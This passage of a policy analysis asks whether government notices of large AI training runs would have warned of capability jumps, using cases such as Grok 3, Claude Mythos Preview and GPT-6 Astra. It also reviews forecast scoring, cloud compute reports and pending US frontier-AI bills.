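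Neither step followed an unusually large training run, for the reasons given in the discussion of post-training. Whether o1 counts as a jump depends on when the faster trend began. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, several months before any reasoning model was public. If the line had already been rising by 14 points a year that summer, o1-preview would have been less than three points above it and would not have counted as a jump. The full o1 would still have been almost six points above it. Measured against the newer line, o1 would not count as a jump, because it was only 2.4 points above it. But that line starts from the score of another reasoning model, so using it means counting the first of the two steps as ordinary progress.

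### Grok 3

xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025. It was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP in training. Its estimated 3.5×10^26 FLOP was almost twelve times the compute used for Grok-2, which had come out six months earlier. At its usual rate of growth, training compute would have doubled in that time.

If xAI used about 100,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation, pre-training would have taken just over 100 days, so a notice sent at the start would have arrived by early November 2024. An official could then have applied the *Rosetta Stone* formula, in which twelve times the compute adds about 0.41 units. One unit is about 23 points on the ECI, judging by the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Grok-2 scored 130.8, so the extra compute alone would have implied a score of about 140. Allowing for six months of better methods would have raised the forecast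 to about 144.

The record in November 2024 was 136.6, and the older trend line, the only one an official could have drawn with any confidence, projected about 134 by February. A forecast of 140 or more was therefore a good reason to expect a jump, and would have justified booking testers and briefing ministers.

Grok 3 scored 139.1, eight points higher than Grok-2 and close to the forecast from compute alone, which made no allowance for improved methods. But o1 had already raised the record to 142.7 in December, while Grok 3 was presumably still in training. DeepSeek-R1 had also scored slightly higher than Grok 3 a month earlier, with a hundredth of the compute. xAI's Grok-3 mini, a smaller version that reasoned before answering, scored two points higher than Grok 3.

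The notice would have been a fair guide to how much xAI was about to improve, because an official can estimate that from two compute figures for the same company. But it would have been poor at predicting whether the frontier was about to move, which also depends on what every other developer does in the meantime. OpenAI moved the frontier that winter with a method that was barely visible in compute figures.

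Ten days after Grok 3, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which used slightly more compute than Grok 3 and scored slightly lower. Transformer reports that many people found it disappointing, and quotes an Epoch AI analyst who thought OpenAI itself considered the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. The two largest training runs known at the time had both produced false alarms in the same month.

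### Claude Mythos Preview

By contrast, a general index would have given little reason for concern about Mythos, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) lists a score of 159.2 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, compared with 158.5 for the line on that date. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's version relies on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, as the online note *Epoch AI* explains. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, gives a cleaner check. It scored 161.0 on the public index, exactly on the line.

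Claude Mythos Preview's jump was in cyber skills. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated network attack, in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it.

The change looks less abrupt when measured by the average number of steps completed. Mythos averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Someone who had followed this average across models could have seen that a full success was getting closer. The same is true of the institute's separate expert-level tasks, each of which tests one skill. No model could complete any of them before April 2025, and Mythos succeeded 73% of the time.

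Even so, Mythos was also ahead of the trend on a gradual measure. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. It is hard to say by how much, because only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or longer, and Mythos completed all six every time. The institute does not know whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

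The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one. Nobody was defending it, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. The institute therefore concludes only that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended systems.

Some evidence suggests that Mythos had an effect outside the laboratory. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. The surge is partly good news, because defenders with early access to the model had been using it to find and repair such flaws. Epoch AI also reports that polls in June and September found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident.

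Anthropic has not published the model's training compute, so it is uncertain whether a notice would have preceded all this. The model probably crossed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already used 3.3×10^25 FLOP more than a year earlier. But a notice would not have mentioned hacking. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 between November 2025 and April 2026. If each had required a notice, an official could not have told from the compute figures which of the five models would break into the network.

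The institute later received a newer version of Mythos, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, where the earlier version had got stuck. That first success counts as another jump under the rule used here. The European rules require no new notice for further training of an already notified model, so this jump would count as a miss.

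### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the hardest of the eight to classify. Epoch AI gives it a score of 166, the highest at the time, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 162. The trend line is at about 164 for Astra's release date, so Astra set a record but stayed close to the trend. On a separate index compiled by Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra scores six points above Sol and level with Fable 5.1, at about 40% of Fable's cost per task.

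Results vary widely by domain. Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, three points behind Fable 5.1. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, up from 65.7% for Sol, and took about half the time per task. The largest gain was on ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar games, where the score in the same harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

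If any test could count as a domain, Astra would be a jump because of those games, and the false alarm at 10^25 would become a hit. One argument for counting the games is that learning an unfamiliar task without instructions is a general skill. But developers now report results on dozens of benchmarks, and nearly every new model will be far above the trend on at least one. To avoid calling nearly every model a jump, the rule counts only security tests, so it leaves out advances whose importance becomes clear later.

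### Training loss as a second measure

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave outsiders a new way to check these verdicts. It gives the log-perplexity, or loss, of the company's models before post-training, measured on a fixed set of data. Loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since fallen below 0.8.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the slower rate, the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have taken more than three and a half years, which supports counting GPT-4 as a jump.

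For later models, loss and the ECI did not move together. The commentator thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI's ECI score rose by 28 points. In 2026 loss began to fall much faster, but the ECI kept rising at about the same rate. Thezvi also finds that GPT-5.5, one of the two models that broke the cyber trends, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, one of the false alarms. If so, the difference between them came mostly from what OpenAI did after pre-training.

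These figures cover only 13 models from one company, and the test data come from OpenAI's own code. OpenAI concedes that the data set is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve may be a measurement artefact. Still, the figures suggest that even an official who could forecast loss perfectly would have missed the jump at o1 and been unable to tell GPT-4.5 from GPT-5.5. OpenAI says nobody could have known beforehand that strong cyber and mathematical skills would appear at these levels of loss.

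### How far to trust the tally

Eight cases are too few for a reliable rate, and hindsight shaped the selection. The models in the table are famous as breakthroughs or disappointments, so ordinary releases are missing. Epoch AI's data include six more models above 10^25 FLOP (Mistral Large 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max), none of which was a jump by the rule. With them included, three of 14 models (21%) are jumps, compared with three of the 13 that required a notice (23%), so knowing that a notice was due hardly changes the odds of a jump.

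Adding hundreds of small models to the test would make the notice look more accurate, even though no one needs a warning system to rule them out. Small models rarely advance the frontier, so the absence of a notice would almost always count as a correct prediction.

The compute figures are estimates, and some are circular. Epoch AI inferred the figure for Claude 3 Opus partly from the model's benchmark scores, so it can't be used to test whether compute predicts scores. Its estimate for Grok 4 depends largely on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. The finding that a 10^26 threshold correctly triggers no notice for GPT-5 also rests on a speculative estimate.

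The ECI scores are also uncertain. The interval for Grok 3 runs from 137.0 to 143.6, so it may have matched o1. Even then it would not count as a jump, because it would not have been clearly ahead. It is more certain that o1 was a jump, since even the bottom of its interval, 140.1, is seven points above the older line. The three-point margin matters most for Astra, which would count as a jump if the margin were one and a half points.

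### What a notice should do to an official's estimate

A signal that appears before every capability jump can still be nearly worthless if it appears almost as often at other times. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose a jump occurs in 20% of quarters, and notices arrive in 90% of the quarters with a jump and 80% of the quarters without one. Over 100 quarters, notices would arrive in 18 of the 20 with a jump and 64 of the 80 without one. Of the 82 quarters with notices, 18 would have a jump, so a notice would raise an official's estimate of the chance of a jump only from 20% to 22%.

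Now suppose the rule is more selective, so that notices arrive in 60% of the quarters with a jump and 15% of those without.

| Result over 100 quarters | Broad notice (90% and 80%) | Selective notice (60% and 15%) |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters with a notice | 82 | 24 |
| Jumps among them | 18 | 12 |
| Chance of a jump after a notice | 22% | 50% |
| Quarters without a notice | 18 | 76 |
| Jumps among them | 2 | 8 |
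| Chance of a jump after silence | 11% | 11% |

The selective notice raises the chance of a jump from 20% to 50%, because it is four times as likely to appear before a jump as at other times. For the broad notice, that ratio is only 1.125. The absence of a notice lowers the chance to about 11% under either rule, but this happens in only 18 quarters out of 100 under the broad rule, compared with 76 under the selective one. However, the selective rule misses eight jumps, while the broad rule misses two. A government that relied on the selective notice would need another way to find the jumps it misses.

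The European threshold behaves much like the broad notice. In the table of eight models, a notice was due for all three jumps and for four of the five other models, close to the invented rates of 90% and 80%. The American threshold was selective when Grok 3 first passed it, but it is becoming less so. Extrapolating from its data, Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

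The hypothetical notice of October 2026 concerns a run of 3×10^26 FLOP, which is smaller than Grok 3's and only three times the size of the developer's last one. If an official had put the chance of a jump at 20%, this notice would justify raising it to 22% at most. A higher threshold would make notices rarer, but judging by past models, size alone is unlikely to produce the 60% and 15% figures in the selective example. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 would have passed any threshold that an earlier model had passed, and o1 would have stayed below all but the lowest thresholds.

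## Designing a notice that warns better

A notice that warns better than the size of a training run alone must contain information that is different before a jump than before an ordinary release. Lawmakers could change what developers report, when they report it and who else has to report. Most changes that catch more jumps also add false alarms, paperwork or risks to trade secrets.

### What the developer reports

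The easiest improvement is to split the compute total by stage. A developer would list its planned compute for pre-training, synthetic data and reasoning training separately, next to the same figures for its previous model. For o1, this breakdown would have shown that OpenAI was starting a new kind of training, even though that training probably added less than a tenth to the total. Developers already budget by stage, so the breakdown would take little extra work. The main drawback is that a leak would show rivals which methods a company was prioritizing.

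Neither the EU nor the U.S. federal government has asked developers to report the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on oversight of the largest AI developers, counts this compute towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, but only as part of one total, as the European guidelines do.

Developers could also report inference compute by stating the largest token budget they will use in tests and the largest they plan to sell. This would help officials anticipate abilities that appear only when a trained model works on a task for a long time. Because a company can quickly change the budget it sells, it would have to report each increase.

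### Forecasts that officials can score

A developer knows more about its next model than any official does, so the notice could include the developer's forecast of the model's capabilities. OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's coding scores show that this is feasible. Under the European guidelines, only developers that dispute their model's classification are asked for forecast results. It would be better to ask every developer for them.

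Suppose the form asks how likely the finished model is to complete a certain simulated network attack at least once in ten attempts. After the tests, the office calculates a Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the model succeeded and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the model succeeds and 0.49 if it fails. A developer that believes the true chance is q can expect an average score of:

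q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q, so a developer does best by reporting the probability it believes. A developer that believes 70% but reports 30% to avoid attention can expect a score of 0.37 instead of 0.21.

The incentive works only if the score has consequences. A company might accept a bad record to avoid months of scrutiny, so the office could test models from poor forecasters more thoroughly. Records would also build up slowly. Twenty questions about each of two models a year would give 40 results, but forecasts about the same model tend to be right or wrong together, so they would provide less evidence than 40 independent forecasts.

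Developers can also be surprised by their own models, so forecasts would be most useful for abilities that earlier models had begun to show.

### When a report is due

A fixed threshold is the simplest trigger, but it goes out of date. The European Commission can change its 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief national governments in September 2025, but Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026 it had not committed to an update. Judging by past models, raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove some false alarms but miss more jumps.

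Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would review the 10^26 threshold at least every two years, and any change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they could be 32 times as large when a change takes effect as they were at the previous review. The under secretary could raise the threshold but could not lower it to account for better training methods.

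The amount of compute needed to meet a cost threshold rises automatically as compute gets cheaper. SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, at first used only a compute threshold. Its drafters later added a minimum cost of $100 million, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recount in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million would rent enough chips for about 1.4×10^26 FLOP. If the price of compute halved, it would pay for 2.9×10^26 FLOP, and the bill would no longer cover smaller runs, even without an amendment. A cost threshold does not adjust for better methods, however.

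An earlier text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, used the same two tests but also covered any model distilled from one that met them. Covering distilled models would close the largest gap in how developers count compute. However, a few chips can distill a model in little more than a day, so requiring a notice for every distilled model could make the important notices easy to miss.

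A threshold could instead be a share of the largest run so far, to keep the number of notices steady. If the share were half, Grok 4's estimated 5×10^26 FLOP would put the threshold at 2.5×10^26, which the invented run would just exceed. The government would have to publish the size of the largest run so that developers knew the threshold. The threshold would also depend on whether unfinished runs counted. When OpenAI released o1, xAI was presumably training Grok 3 with almost nine times as much compute as o1. If that run had counted, o1 would have fallen below the threshold.

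Developers have used effective compute as a trigger in their own safety policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) called for new tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (also 2023) used a twofold rise. The invented run would pass four times its predecessor's effective compute on about day 50 if methods had improved threefold, or day 25 if they had improved sixfold.

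Such a trigger would catch some jumps that come from better methods, but it is hard to write into law. Published estimates of yearly efficiency gains vary so widely that the finished run could have anywhere from six to 150 times its predecessor's effective compute. The developer can narrow this range by comparing old and new methods on small models, but outsiders would have to trust the developer's results.

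Repeat reports are easier to enforce. A developer could file again when pre-training ends, when reasoning training begins and whenever its planned total compute rises by a quarter. SB 1047 had a similar rule, under which a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3×10^25 FLOP would have counted as a new covered model, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Under that rule, the invented model would count as new after 6×10^25 FLOP of reasoning training. OpenAI's reasoning training for o1 probably used far less than 3×10^25 FLOP, so a developer should also have to report when it starts using a new kind of training, however little compute it takes.

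### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover large AI companies, such as those that spend more than a set amount on AI research or compute each year. They argue that a system's abilities increasingly come from its scaffold and the compute used to run it, which a rule based on training compute ignores. Some risks, such as an employee sabotaging a company's safety systems, also don't come from any one model. The United States has only five to ten companies at the frontier, and its regulators already supervise banks and insurers as whole companies.

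This approach would reduce misses. OpenAI would have had the same duties whether o1 was a new model or an update to GPT-4o, and Anthropic could not have skipped reporting the later version of Mythos on the grounds that it had already reported an earlier one. But coverage alone gives no warning, because a company stays on the list in ordinary quarters as well as exceptional ones. The law still has to set the dates and events that require a report.

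Heim and Koessler and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argue instead that compute remains the best first filter. Spending totals are available later than compute estimates and depend on accounting choices. A newcomer could also complete the hypothetical training run for about $210 million in chip rental, well below a spending threshold of $1 billion a year.

American proposals now combine the two approaches. The table compares the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, the final bill, and Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework. Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the draft, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises Anthropic's framework.

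| Proposal | Model | Revenue | AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| June House draft | Above 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million a year | No test |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Above 10^26 FLOP | Over $50 million in three years | And at least $1 billion in three years |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Above 10^26 FLOP | Over $5 billion in three years | And at least $10 billion in three years |
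| Anthropic's framework | "Very large" | Over $500 million a year from AI | Or over $1 billion a year on research |

The choice between "and" and "or" matters for a company that does research in secret. If it trained a very large model and spent $3 billion a year but sold nothing, Anthropic's test would cover it, but it would fail the FRONTIER Act's revenue test and so would not count as a large developer under the Act. It would still have to report serious safety incidents, but not register or undergo an annual audit.

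### Checking with whoever owns the chips

Cloud companies and data-centre owners could report the chip-hours each large customer uses, which would give officials a figure that does not come from the developer. Biden's executive order required owners of large computing clusters to report them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks.

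The hypothetical pre-training run uses 78,000 chips for sixteen weeks, or about 210 million chip-hours. An official who received that figure from a cloud company could calculate that the run used at most 7.5×10^26 FLOP, even with every chip at peak speed throughout. At a more realistic 30–50% utilisation, the total would be between 2.2×10^26 and 3.7×10^26 FLOP, which is consistent with the developer's notice.

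Chip-hours would also make reasoning training easier to detect than FLOP do, because reasoning training uses chips less efficiently. Adding 6×10^25 FLOP of reasoning training raises total compute by 20%, but it raises chip-hours by 40% if that training runs at 20% utilisation, and by 160% at 5% utilisation. An unexpectedly large chip-hour total would give the official a reason to ask what the developer was doing.

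Reports from cloud providers would reduce misses caused by false or incomplete notices, but they would expose customers' business and would not cover foreign clouds. They also add little when the developer owns the data centre, because both reports then come from the same company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving independent auditors secure access to non-public records, including those showing how a company allocates its compute. They could then check the notice against the company's own logs.

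### From notice to test

A notice is most useful when it starts a series of tests. An office could use the advance warning to book testers, test a saved copy of the model during pre-training, and test it again with large inference budgets after reasoning training. A false alarm would then take up some weeks of testers' time, and ministers would not have to act until test results supported the warning.

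A Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would make this link compulsory. It would require developers to submit systems that crossed a compute threshold to an Energy Department programme for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The White House also sought early access to models in a June 2026 executive order, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

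A different House bill would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). These reports should produce fewer false alarms than compute notices, because they concern what a model can do. But they would come later, since a developer can't find a capability until some version of the model has it.

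Under the FRONTIER Act, independent organisations assess the safety practices of very large developers and report at least every six months. The invented model could go from the start of pre-training to the end of reasoning training in a little over five months, so all of its training could fit between two reports. The assessors could choose to report more often, and they would know from a training notice when to do so.

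### The bills before Congress

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, after releasing a draft in June with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The act would not restore the advance notices that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists registration, safety plans, audits and incident reports, but no duty to announce a training run.

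Registration would give officials only a vague signal. A large developer would have to state its name, addresses, owners and contacts, but not its compute or training plans. A company that first qualified by starting a 10^26 FLOP run would have 90 days to register, so if pre-training took sixteen weeks, it could register with only about three weeks left. Large developers would also send the government a summary of risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries could alert officials to a dangerous model before its release, but only after the model existed.

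Anthropic has privately shown lawmakers a draft bill of its own. It would require developers to test their models and have outside evaluators review them, and the government could block a model only by asking a federal judge. Neither Baker Botts nor Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* mentions a notice of training runs. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

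In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were working on a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but Semafor reported that they had not published the text. Senators were also considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

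Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote in December. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described AI legislation as an opportunity for the new Congress, which meets in January. Bills the outgoing Congress has not passed by then will lapse.

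Both parties support mandatory safety frameworks for frontier developers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. For now, the EU's AI Act is the only measure discussed here that clearly requires a developer to report a large training run to a government.

### The invented notice, rewritten

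The developer could improve its October notice by adding its plans for later training, results from its small-scale trials and a forecast. Its cloud provider could also file a separate report. The table shows what the official could learn from each version.

| Question | Original notice | Improved notice |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the pre-training run? | 3×10^26 FLOP, three times the last one | The same, with both runs counted by one method |
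| How much other training is planned? | Not stated | 6×10^25 FLOP of reasoning training, six times as much as before, and 2×10^25 for synthetic data |
| Have the methods improved? | Not stated | Fourfold more efficient in small trials |
| How likely is a new cyber ability? | Not stated | 30% chance of completing a simulated attack that no model has completed |
| How long can the model work on a task? | Not stated | Up to 100 million tokens, in tests and for customers |
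| When can testers examine it? | Not stated | Mid-December, early March and late April |
| Can anyone confirm the compute? | Only by investigating | The cloud provider will report chip-hours each month |

The official can now make a more specific forecast. If compute has its average effect, the larger run and better methods add 0.42 units of capability. Reasoning training adds another 0.15 if it is half as useful as pre-training, or 0.30 if it is equally useful. The total is between 0.57 and 0.72, compared with 0.55 for the usual trend.

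The three-point margin for counting past jumps equals about 0.13 units, so the new model would count as a jump if it gained more than 0.68 units. The improved notice therefore makes a jump look plausible, whereas the original gave no reason to expect one. The model could still fall outside this range, because individual models often differ from the average and a fourfold gain in small trials may not hold at full scale. The forecast is strong enough to justify booking testers for all three dates, but not issuing a public warning.

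The notice would also stay current. If the developer decided in February to use 3×10^26 FLOP for reasoning training, its planned total would rise from 3.8×10^26 to 6.2×10^26, and it would have to file again.
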